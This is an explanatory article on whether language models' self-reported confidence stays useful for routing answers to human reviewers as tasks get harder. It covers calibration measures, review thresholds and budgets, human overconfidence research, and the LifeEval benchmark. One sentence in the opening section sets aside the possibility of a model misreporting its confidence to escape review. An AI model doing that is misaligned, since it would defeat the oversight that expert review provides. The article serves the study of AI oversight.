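# Whether AI models' confidence in their own answers stays informative on tasks harder than their training data

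## Confidence scores, calibration and the review of low-confidence answers

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can attach a self-assessed confidence to each answer, a number that estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. Organisations that receive more answers than their experts can read may send only the low-confidence answers to a human expert and release the rest unchecked. This arrangement, called confidence-triggered review, works only as long as the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

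In mathematics, expert time has already run short. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a large batch of results on open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. The batch contained 722 papers on 372 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14 others.

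After a computer has checked a proof, an expert must still judge whether the formal statement in Lean matches what mathematicians meant by the question. El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured that work for ten results that OpenAI published in August. The statements took up 55.6 kilobytes, compared with 20.6 megabytes for the proofs, but they contained 218 purpose-built definitions that someone must read and approve.

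Few other fields have anything like Lean. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem across scientific research, where candidate solutions can arrive faster than qualified people can read them. If experts have time to review only one answer in five, they need a way to choose which one. Choosing the answers in which the model has the least confidence is a natural approach, since a confidence score is easy to obtain and can come with every answer. But expert review matters most on hard and unfamiliar questions, where a confidence score that worked on easier questions may not work. Everything below assumes that models do not misreport their confidence to avoid review.

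### Three ways to obtain a confidence score

Suppose someone asks a model what year the Tay Bridge in Scotland collapsed. The answer is 1879, but 1878 is a plausible mistake because the bridge opened that year. The confidence values in this example are made up.

The simplest way to get a model's confidence in an answer is to ask for it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, prompted models to give their best guess and a number between 0 and 1 for how likely that guess was to be right. A model might answer 1879 with a stated confidence of 0.85. This method works on any question and needs no access to the model's internals, but some models give nearly the same high number every time. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models of three to nine billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether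 or not they are right.

Token probability comes from the way the model produces text. It writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and it assigns a probability to each. If the model writes 1879 as "18" and then "79", with probabilities 0.95 and 0.60, the whole answer has probability 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. Long answers would always score low on this measure, so researchers often take the geometric mean over the $T$ tokens of the answer:

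$$c_{\text{token}} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T}$$

Here that gives √0.57, or about 0.75. Computing the score requires access to the model's output probabilities, which not every provider offers, and the score depends heavily on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only that text. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it.

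Sample agreement is $n_{\text{maj}}/K$, where $K$ is the number of times a model answers the same question and $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the number of replies that give the most common answer. If seven of ten replies give 1879, two give 1878 and one gives 1880, the agreement is 0.7. Measuring it takes $K$ times as much computation as a single reply. The score also has a floor, since even random guessing produces agreement of about one quarter on a four-option question. Agreement is misleading when a model repeats the same mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 replies per question from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on graduate-level science questions with four options. Where at least 80% of the replies agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

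None of these signals is clearly the best. On 50 of the science questions, Ding found that correctness had a rank correlation of 0.31 with agreement and 0.21 with stated confidence, but with so few questions the margins of error overlap widely. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) lists other methods that need training: separate models that learn to predict another model's errors, and probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. A trained method can pick up information that the model's stated confidence lacks, but its training data may not resemble the questions it is later used on.

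### Measuring calibration and error discrimination

Scoring a set of confidence values requires an answer key, the reference answers used to determine which of the model's answers are correct. Here $c_i$ is the confidence of answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The table below lists ten made-up answers.

| Answer | Confidence $c_i$ | Correct? | Squared error $(c_i - y_i)^2$ |
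|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | no | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.6 | no | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.3 | no | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.3 | no | 0.09 |

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level:

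$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

The model in the table falls short of this. It is right 75% of the time at confidence scores of both 0.9 and 0.6, and never right at 0.3.

Overconfidence is average confidence minus average accuracy:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

The model's average confidence is 0.66 and it gets six of ten answers right, so its overconfidence is 0.06. That figure is small only because the model is too confident at 0.9 and 0.3 but not confident enough at 0.6, and these differences partly cancel.

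Expected calibration error (ECE, or simply calibration error) prevents most of this cancelling. It sorts the answers into $M$ groups $B_m$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy within each group regardless of its direction, and weights each gap by the size of the group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

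For the table, this is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.18. The result depends on the choice of groups, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that researchers rarely justify that choice.

The Brier score needs no groups. It averages the squared errors in the last column:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

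The squared errors sum to 1.86, so the score is 0.186 (lower is better). Nearly half of the total comes from answer 4, a wrong answer the model gave with 0.9 confidence.

Error discrimination is a different property: how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

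$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

Here $c^{+}$ is the confidence of the correct answer and $c^{-}$ that of the wrong one. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 15 pairs and the two answers tie in 6, so AUROC is (15 + 3)/24 = 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

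These measures are easy to compute on any test that has an answer key, but developers rarely publish them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine model families, including releases such as GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### How calibration and discrimination come apart

Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 hard questions right and gives 20% confidence on every answer. Its calibration error is zero, because all the answers fall into one group whose confidence and accuracy are both 0.2. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every pair of a correct and a wrong answer is tied. The confidence scores match the model's overall accuracy but don't show which answers are wrong, so a reviewer who can read only 20 of the answers would do no better using the scores than choosing at random.

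The Brier score does not show the problem either. This model scores 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, better than the 0.186 of the more useful model in the table. A constant confidence equal to the accuracy $a$ always scores $a(1-a)$, which shrinks as a test becomes very hard or very easy, so Brier scores from tests of different difficulty are not directly comparable. On the table's ten questions, a constant confidence of 0.6 would score 0.24, worse than the model's 0.186.

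Xia and colleagues ran a simulation with 100,000 questions whose difficulty varied at random. Giving every question the same confidence produced a calibration error of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50. A score based only on each question's difficulty, ignoring the answer, reached an AUROC of 0.83. On questions of equal difficulty, that score is constant, so its AUROC drops to 0.5. A good AUROC on a mixed test may therefore mean only that the confidence score separates easy questions from hard ones. Testing only on hard questions can reveal this weakness.

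Calibration can also worsen while the ranking of answers stays the same. If the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in the table are changed to 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, AUROC stays at 0.75 but calibration error doubles to about 0.36. Whether this harms the review depends on how the overseer selects answers.

### The review threshold and the review budget

A review threshold is a fixed confidence level below which every answer goes to a person. According to *READY or Not* (2026), the idea goes back to Chow's reject rule, which determines when a classifier should abstain. A review budget is the share of answers that people have time to check. Under a budget, reviewers start with the lowest-confidence answer and work upward until their time runs out.

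With a threshold of 0.7, six answers in the table go to review and the four at 0.9 are released. An overseer who took the confidence at face value would expect one in ten of the released answers to be wrong, but one in four is. Calibration matters here because it lets the overseer predict the error rate a threshold will produce. After the change to 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, the same threshold would send nothing to review. A review budget is unaffected by that change because it uses only the order of the scores. With time for two answers, reviewers would still pick answers 9 and 10 and find two of the four errors. With time for six, they would find three. In both cases they would miss answer 4, which is a confident error, meaning a wrong answer with enough confidence to escape review.

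An overseer can always reduce the number of confident errors by reviewing more answers, but Nie and colleagues note that moving the threshold only selects a different trade-off among those the score already allows. They add that AUROC covers every threshold, while a real review uses only one. Two scores with the same AUROC can therefore miss very different numbers of errors at the threshold an organisation uses.

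The review budget also limits how many errors reviewers can catch, however good the confidence score is. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of wrong answers that nobody reviews. With $B$ reviews and $W$ wrong answers, that share cannot fall below $1 - B/W$ when there are more wrong answers than reviews. In the paper's test, reviewers could check 144 answers and 360 were wrong, so at least 60% of the errors had to go unreviewed. The problem is worse on harder tasks because the model makes more errors. If reviewers can read 20 of every 100 answers, a perfect ranking lets them catch all ten errors when the model is right 90% of the time, but only 20 of 50 when it is right half the time. Park and colleagues also argue that the least certain answer is not always the best one to read first, because reviewers can fix some errors immediately but need long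 reconstruction to fix others.

Overseers usually use past cases to set the confidence threshold below which answers are reviewed. In *The Checking Problem*, a study of document work in financial services, Ahuja (2026) chose the threshold on half of the cases and applied it to the other half. Reviewers had no basis for skipping any output from tools that gave no confidence, while they needed to review an average of 49% of the output from tools that cited sources and stated a confidence. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) have experts judge a sample of outputs before deployment and use the experts' verdicts to set the threshold. As verdicts accumulated in a financial question-answering test, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to about 24%, and around 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Both procedures set the threshold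 from a sample, so there is no reason to expect the same error rate on later questions that are harder than those in the sample.

### What "harder than the training distribution" can mean

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit a model or a confidence method and the data it is later applied to. Such shifts can worsen calibration. In one comparison from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), calibration error rose from 0.18 on data from the training distribution to 0.31 on data from outside it. But an overseer can't tell from a figure like this what to expect elsewhere, because "harder" covers at least three situations.

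The subject matter may be unfamiliar. Instead of asking about the Tay Bridge, someone might ask when a provincial bridge that few texts mention collapsed. The question is no more complicated, but the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. If ten replies give ten different years, agreement is low and the answer goes to a reviewer. But the model may instead give the date of the one famous disaster it knows, replying 1879 every time. The wrong answer then has perfect agreement and ranks among the most confident, so neither a lower threshold nor a modest review budget reliably helps. Probes and other trained methods face an additional risk, since the internal patterns that signalled an error in one subject may mean something else in another.

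The problems may be of a familiar kind but harder, such as a calculation that takes twenty steps when the training examples took five. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the model gets 77% of the five-step problems right and 36% of the twenty-step ones. Confidence that reflects how familiar the problem looks will stay near its old level while accuracy falls by about half. If longer problems still receive somewhat lower confidence, the ranking of answers by confidence can remain useful, and a fixed review budget then keeps working after a fixed confidence threshold has stopped. But *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, found that token confidence became less calibrated and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones as tasks grew more complex. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, calibration error reached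 0.55 on questions about science diagrams, while the models' error typically stayed below 0.05 on simpler science questions. The test sets also differed in format, so difficulty may not account for the whole gap.

Finally, evaluators may be unable to check the answers. A model asked whether the Tay Bridge would have survived the storm with stronger piers can answer with 70% confidence, and that figure might even be well calibrated, but nobody has an answer key to test it against. Without a key, an overseer cannot compute any of the measures above or choose a threshold from past errors. A faulty key can be worse than none. Ahuja found one wrong entry in the study's own key. The error had caused two models to be marked wrong for correct answers and made a third look perfect because it gave the same wrong answer. Training a confidence method on such labels teaches it to predict what the graders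 accept, which may differ from what is true.

Expert review has the same weakness. In February 2026 OpenAI submitted proof attempts for First Proof, a set of ten research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had at first believed its attempt on problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after the organisers published their commentary and other mathematicians analysed the proof.

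## Why people are overconfident on hard tasks: the hard-easy and Dunning–Kruger effects

Psychologists compared people's confidence with their accuracy for decades before anyone did so for language models. They found that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. A related claim, the Dunning–Kruger effect, holds that the people who perform worst overrate themselves most. Researchers disagree about how much these patterns reflect a flaw in human thinking and how much they would arise in any judge with imperfect information. This matters for AI because a language model always has imperfect information, so it could show the same patterns even if it lacks human flaws.

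### Human confidence on easy and hard questions

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on difficulty in 1977. A research review from the year before, *Calibration of Probabilities* by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), describes them. Participants chose between two answers and then gave a probability, from 0.5 to 1, that their choice was right. (Anyone less than 50% sure should have chosen the other answer.)

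Two of the tasks were close to impossible. In one, participants judged from children's drawings whether the child was European or Asian. In the other, they predicted from stock charts whether the price would be up or down three weeks later. They got 53% of the drawings and 47% of the stocks right, about the same as guessing, and their accuracy did not rise with their confidence. In another task, participants judged whether a European or an American had written a handwriting sample. Those who had first studied ten labelled examples got 71% right, against 51% for those who had studied unlabelled ones, and were also much better calibrated.

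The researchers then sorted general-knowledge questions by difficulty. People were overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones. To check whether the sorting had created this pattern, the researchers wrote separate hard and easy tests and gave them to new groups of 48 and 45 people. The results were essentially the same.

Across 16 experiments, average accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two had a correlation of 0.91, so people evidently noticed that some tests were harder, but they did not lower their confidence nearly enough.

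Expertise did not improve calibration once difficulty was equal. Psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about other subjects, and got 76% right on both. Their calibration was no better in psychology, although Lichtenstein and colleagues had expected the students to know the limits of their knowledge better in their own field. Weather forecasters, by contrast, were well calibrated. They had assigned probabilities every day for years and could check each forecast against the next day's weather.

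### How noisy evidence produces the hard-easy effect

Suppose that a person's confidence $c$ follows the true chance of success $p$ only partly:

$$c = 0.35 + 0.5p$$

| Question | True chance $p$ | Average confidence $c$ | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.825 | −0.125 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Hard | 0.20 | 0.45 | +0.25 |

The person is underconfident on the easy question and overconfident on the hard one. This happens whenever confidence rises by less than one point for each one-point rise in $p$, the true chance of being right. If confidence equals $p$ at the value $m$ and rises with slope $b$, overconfidence is $(1-b)(m-p)$, so it grows steadily as questions get harder.

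A slope below 1 may look like a mistake, but it can be the best response to noisy evidence. Imagine that the person never sees $p$ itself, only an impression $s = p + e$, where $e$ is random error. An unusually strong impression probably owes something to luck, so the best estimate lies between the impression and the average chance $m$:

$$c = m + b(s - m), \qquad b = \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\text{Var}(p) + \text{Var}(e)}$$

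If the average chance is 0.7 and the error varies as much as the true chances do, then $b$ is 0.5 and the formula becomes $c = 0.35 + 0.5s$. Because the errors cancel out on average, this formula gives the confidence values in the table. Statisticians call this pull toward the average "regression to the mean."

Yet this person is well calibrated in the usual sense. The hard-easy effect appears only if a researcher groups the questions by their true difficulty, which the person could not see.

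Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used this point to explain a contradiction between two bodies of research. Some researchers had averaged people's estimates for events of known probability and found them too cautious. Others had counted how many answers given with a particular confidence were right, and found overconfidence. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data. They then reproduced both with a model in which people form a true judgment and random error disturbs it.

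Suppose instead that confidence and the true chance of success both average 70%, have the same spread, and have a correlation of 0.5. Questions with a 95% chance of success then get an average confidence of 82.5%, which looks like underconfidence. But only 82.5% of the answers given with 95% confidence are right, which looks like overconfidence.

An overseer who sets a review threshold sees each answer's confidence but not its true difficulty, so the second comparison is the relevant one. If the overseer applies the threshold only to hard questions, however, the hard-easy effect matters again, because there are no easier questions to offset the overconfidence on hard ones.

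### How much of the effect remains after correction

Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out exactly when the effect must appear. Let $a$ be a person's accuracy on a test and $\bar{c}$ their average confidence. The hard-easy effect means that overconfidence falls as accuracy rises, so this covariance is negative:

$$\text{Cov}(a,\ \bar{c} - a) = \text{Cov}(a, \bar{c}) - \text{Var}(a)$$

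The hard-easy effect appears whenever confidence rises less than one for one with accuracy. Even a person whose confidence in each answer exactly matches their chance of being right will show the effect across short tests, because bad luck lowers the score on one test without changing confidence. That test then looks hard, and the person looks overconfident on it. Merkle calculated that, when the true chances are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the effect is certain to appear as long as the random error in reported confidence has a variance below 0.167. Estimates of this variance from real experiments are between 0.015 and 0.03. Finding a hard-easy effect therefore does not show what caused it.

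The size of the hard-easy effect could still be informative. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) tried to measure how much of the effect remains after removing its statistical causes. They started with how the questions were chosen. Quiz writers like surprising facts, so sensible reasoning tends to fail on their questions. The researchers compared 95 sets of such selected questions with 35 sets drawn at random from a defined pool, such as all the countries in the world. Average confidence was 73% for both kinds, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones. Overconfidence was therefore 9 percentage points on the selected questions and only 1 point on the random ones.

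Random sets are easier, which might explain the difference in overconfidence. When Juslin and colleagues compared only hard sets with the same accuracy of 65%, overconfidence was 0.10 for selected questions and 0.05 for random ones. Selection therefore accounted for about half of the overconfidence on the selected questions.

They also corrected the random sets from their own laboratory for two other problems. First, random error near the ends of the confidence scale can push an answer in only one direction. Second, because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, chance error in measured accuracy affects both difficulty and overconfidence, as in Merkle's example. They removed the second problem by measuring difficulty on one half of the questions and overconfidence on the other half. Before correction, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each additional point of accuracy. Either correction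 alone reduced the slope to about 0.4, and both together reduced it to 0.20, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The paper advises caution about the last figure, since errors in the two corrections could add up and it rests on only 17 data sets. Other psychologists had defended overconfidence as a real bias, including Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), who responded to both the psychological and the methodological objections in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*. But Juslin and colleagues point out that the studies supporting this view used difficult questions, on which statistical effects alone would make people look overconfident. They found no study with randomly drawn questions and accuracy above 75% in which people were significantly overconfident.

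The gap on hard questions can still do harm, because people who gave 0.73 confidence and got 64% right were wrong more often than they expected. The corrections cast doubt on whether a special bias in human thinking caused the gap.

### Do weak performers fail to notice their own errors?

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, studied weak performers rather than hard questions. They ran four studies with students at Cornell University. In the first, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers scored the students on how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. Students in the bottom quarter ranked at the 12th percentile on average, but placed their own ability at the 58th. The other three studies used tests with definite right answers.

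| Test | Students | Bottom quarter: percentile (own estimate) | Bottom quarter: correct answers (own estimate) | Top quarter: percentile (own estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, 20 questions | 45 | 12 (62) | 9.6 (14.2) | 86 (68) |
| Grammar, 20 questions | 84 | 10 (61) | 9.2 (12.9) | 89 (70) |
| Logic, 10 card problems | 140 | 13 (53) | 0.3 (5.5) | 90 (79) |

Kruger and Dunning argued that weak performers often fail to see their mistakes because recognising a right answer takes the same skills as finding it. Someone who does not know a grammar rule will break it and not notice. Several weeks after giving students a grammar test, Kruger and Dunning asked 17 from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter to grade five other students' tests. These grades correlated with the true scores at an average of 0.37 for the weak students and 0.66 for the strong ones. The weak students also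 did not lower their opinion of their own work after seeing better answers.

The objection to all this starts with regression to the mean. In the first logic study, students' estimates were barely correlated with their results, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.19. On average, students guessed that their test score was at the 61st percentile. If every student had guessed 61, the bottom quarter would have overrated themselves by 49 points and the top quarter would have underrated themselves by 25. The actual errors were 50 and 18 points.

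Random numbers produce a similar pattern. Suppose 1,000 people each get a random percentile and a random, unrelated estimate of it. The bottom quarter has an average percentile of 12.5 and an average estimate of 50, so it overrates itself by 37.5 points. The top quarter underrates itself by the same amount. A graph of the results would suggest that weak performers are prone to overconfidence and strong ones to modesty, even though nobody in the group has any insight into their own performance.

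Kruger and Dunning had foreseen this objection and argued that regression alone should produce equal errors at both ends, whereas their bottom quarter was nearly four times as far off as the top. But regression produces equal errors only if the average person makes an average estimate. If the imaginary people's estimates centre on 65 instead of 50, the bottom quarter overrates itself by 52.5 points and the top quarter underrates itself by only 22.5. In *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?*, Krueger and Mueller (2002) attributed the pattern to regression combined with most people's belief that they are better than average. Kruger and Dunning replied that the critics had used unreliable tests.

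Percentiles also make the errors look larger. According to an article in Fortune (2023), comparing students with their peers instead of with their own scores greatly exaggerates how wrong the weakest were. In the first logic study, the bottom quarter overestimated its rank by 50 percentile points but its score by 4.6 questions out of 20, which is still a large error of 23 percentage points.

Kruger and Dunning's best evidence against a purely statistical explanation is a training experiment. In each problem, students saw four cards and a rule, such as "if the card has a vowel on one side, it must have an odd number on the other", and decided which cards to turn over to test the rule. After the test, half of the students got a short lesson in solving such problems and the other half did an unrelated task. All of them then looked at their own answers again and re-estimated how many were correct.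 In the bottom quarter, trained students lowered their average estimate from 5.3 to 1.0, while untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. Regression to the mean cannot explain this, because the lesson came after the test and could not change anyone's score.

The experiment shows that people recognise mistakes once they learn the right method. It shows less about how well weak performers can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, since these students had almost no right answers. Untrained students in the bottom quarter correctly marked only 3.5 of their ten answers as right or wrong, on average. But a student who gets nearly all ten wrong and believes six are right will misjudge about six, so this figure mostly reflects their overconfidence. The grading of other students' tests comes closer to measuring how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, though only 36 students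 took part.

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) separated the two explanations with a mathematical model, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence in low performers*. Their imaginary test-taker starts with a belief about their own ability, judges whether each answer is right, and updates the belief accordingly. A simplified version shows the idea. If a person has a share $a$ of the answers right and misjudges a share $\varepsilon$ of both right and wrong answers, the share that seems right is

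$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)a$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, someone who got 20% right counts 35% as right, and someone who got 90% right counts 70% as right. Both are equally good at judging their answers, but the weak performer is overconfident and the strong one underconfident. Kruger and Dunning's claim also requires $\varepsilon$ to be larger for weak performers. If the person who got 20% right misjudges 40% of their answers, they count 44% as right. Jansen and colleagues fitted both versions to large repetitions of the grammar and logic studies, and the version in which weak performers misjudge more of their answers fitted better.

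Other tests favour the statistical explanation. *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (Gignac and Zajenkowski, 2020) compared the self-rated intelligence of 929 adults with their scores on a reasoning test. If low ability impairs self-assessment, low scorers' ratings should scatter more widely, or the line relating ratings to scores should bend at the lower end. The study found little sign of either. *A statistical explanation of the Dunning–Kruger effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) showed that the lower and upper limits of a test score can produce the pattern without any psychological cause, because people at the bottom have little room to underrate themselves.

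These results conflict less than their titles suggest, because rating one's general intelligence is a different judgment from deciding whether one has just answered a question correctly. Only the second resembles a model's confidence in an answer. For that judgment, regression probably produces much of weak performers' overconfidence, and their lower ability to spot errors adds to it.

### Which explanations could apply to a machine

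People may overrate themselves to protect their self-esteem, and language models have no obvious equivalent of this motive. But the explanation based on noisy evidence applies to models too, because any system that estimates its chance of success from imperfect signals does best by pulling its estimates toward an average. The only average available is from the questions the system was fitted on.

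The earlier formula shows what happens when questions become harder. Suppose a model's confidence is $c = 0.35 + 0.5s$, which is the best estimate when the average chance of success is 0.7. If the average falls to 0.4 while the spread of the questions and the noise stay the same, the best estimate becomes $0.2 + 0.5s$ (ignoring the limits at 0 and 1). If the model keeps using the old formula, every confidence value is 0.15 too high, so only 65% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Reviewing only answers below a set confidence would therefore let through more errors than intended, but reviewing a fixed number of the least confident answers would still select the same ones, because the order of the scores doesn't change.

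The limits of the scale also contribute to overconfidence in models. Agreement among a model's sampled answers to a four-option question can't fall below 25%, so a model that gets only 10% of such questions right must show agreement at least 15 points above its accuracy. Question selection is another likely cause. Test makers who keep only the questions that earlier models got wrong are selecting as quiz writers do when they choose surprising facts, and this may produce more overconfidence than a random sample of equally hard tasks would.

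Kruger and Dunning's own explanation could also carry over, since a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question may also lack the knowledge to check its answer. They noted an exception: people can recognize their inability when they have no idea where to begin, which is why most people know they cannot translate Slovenian proverbs. A language model can usually produce a plausible answer to almost anything, so it may lack this sign that a question is beyond its ability.

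### Tests of the Dunning–Kruger effect in language models

In *The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models*, Singh, Devkota and colleagues (2023) gave chat models 40 questions and asked for confidence ratings before and after each answer. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave high confidence on all 40 and got 15 wrong. Singh and colleagues likened such results to the Dunning–Kruger effect but said their evidence was not definitive. High confidence in wrong answers is not enough to show that effect, which is the claimed tendency of weak performers to overrate themselves more than strong ones do.

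*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested that claim more directly. Six models answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages, with between 90 and 1,000 questions for each language. They ranged from Mistral 7B, a small open model, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and all are now well behind the best systems. The study made two comparisons:

- Between models, it averaged each model's results over all the languages and asked whether weaker models overrated themselves more.
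- Within a model, it computed overconfidence for each language separately and asked whether the model overrated itself more in the languages it knew less well.

The second comparison is closer to the problem of hard tasks, because an overseer usually has one model and a changing set of questions.

The study's graphs showed the expected pattern in both comparisons. Mistral and Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, were overconfident, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its accuracy. Individual models were more overconfident in rare programming languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon than in Python and JavaScript, where some were underconfident.

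The paper's statistics support this less well than its graphs do. In the study, models stated their confidence in each answer as a number, and they also chose which of two questions they were more confident about. A rating system like the one used in chess turned these choices into scores between 0 and 1. Such scores can rank questions, but they have no absolute level, so subtracting accuracy from them does not measure overconfidence.

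A further problem is that the paper's correlation tables relate performance to the gap between stated confidence and the pairwise score, rather than to the gap between confidence and accuracy. The rank correlation is 0.775, so this gap tended to be larger where performance was better. If the gap did measure overestimation, as the paper assumes, that would be the reverse of the Dunning–Kruger effect. The table also gives identical correlations and p-values for the six models and the 37 languages. The p-value for the rank correlation is about 0.00000002, but with six models even a perfect match in order would give a p-value of about 0.003. The row for the models therefore looks like a copy of the row for the languages.

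The study also did not test whether the pattern goes beyond regression to the mean, so the effect may be purely statistical. A model whose confidence fell by half a point for every point of lost accuracy would produce the same graphs, even if its confidence separated correct from incorrect answers equally well in COBOL and Python. Researchers could test this by comparing AUROC, which measures that separation, in the two languages. Pulling every estimate toward the average doesn't change how the answers rank, so a clearly lower AUROC in COBOL would be evidence that the model is also worse at recognising its own mistakes there.

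## How language models' overconfidence grows with question difficulty

COBOL questions differ from Python questions in more than difficulty, and nobody knows a model's true chance of answering any particular question correctly. A cleaner experiment would change only the difficulty and score every answer against a known probability. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) used death statistics to build such an experiment, called LifeEval.

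### LifeEval: questions with known odds

LifeEval gives a model a person's sex and an age they have reached. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and estimates the probability that this guess is within a given number of years of the truth. For example, one question is about an American man who has lived to at least 25, and it allows an error of five years.

Scoring the guess doesn't require knowing when any actual man died. The US Social Security Administration publishes life tables, which give the chance $q_i$ that a person who reaches age $i$ will die at that age. For someone who has reached age $a$, the chance of living to age $i$ is

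$$S_i = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j)$$

and the chance of dying within $r$ years of the guessed age $k$ is

$$p(k, r) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i$$

If a model guesses that a 95-year-old woman will die at 96, with an allowed error of one year, the guess is correct if she dies at 95, 96 or 97. If her chances of dying at those ages, if she reached each one, were 0.25, 0.27 and 0.30 (made-up figures), the guess would have a probability of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.27 + 0.75 × 0.73 × 0.30 = 0.62 of being correct. A well-calibrated model would state 62% confidence. For a 25-year-old man, the same one-year margin covers only a small share of the possible ages at death, so even the best guess will probably be wrong.

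The allowed error, or radius, is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. A wider radius makes the question easier without changing anything else about it. Michael and colleagues define a question's difficulty as the probability that the best possible guess fails. Over the whole test, the best possible guesses succeed 56.8% of the time on average.

The test covered eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Ten of them made guesses that succeeded 53% to 55% of the time, close to the maximum, and the smallest, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, had a success rate of 48%. Most of the overconfidence must therefore come from the stated confidence and not from bad guesses. From the smallest radius, one year, to the largest, 20 years, the true chance of success rose by 82 points, from 9.6% to 92.0%, while average confidence rose by only 46, from 34.2% to 80.5%.

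Models differ widely around this average. For each model, the researchers fitted a line relating overconfidence to difficulty and reported its slope, the hard-easy coefficient. When guesses are close to the best possible, a coefficient of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a coefficient of 1 means that confidence does not change with difficulty.

| Model | Type, according to the study | Average confidence | Average success | Hard-easy coefficient | Answers with strong signs of life-table use |
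|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.053 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.092 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | reasoning | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.180 | 0.1% |
| o3 | reasoning | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.189 | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | chat | 63.6% | 53.8% | 0.192 | 34.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | reasoning | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.327 | 0.3% |
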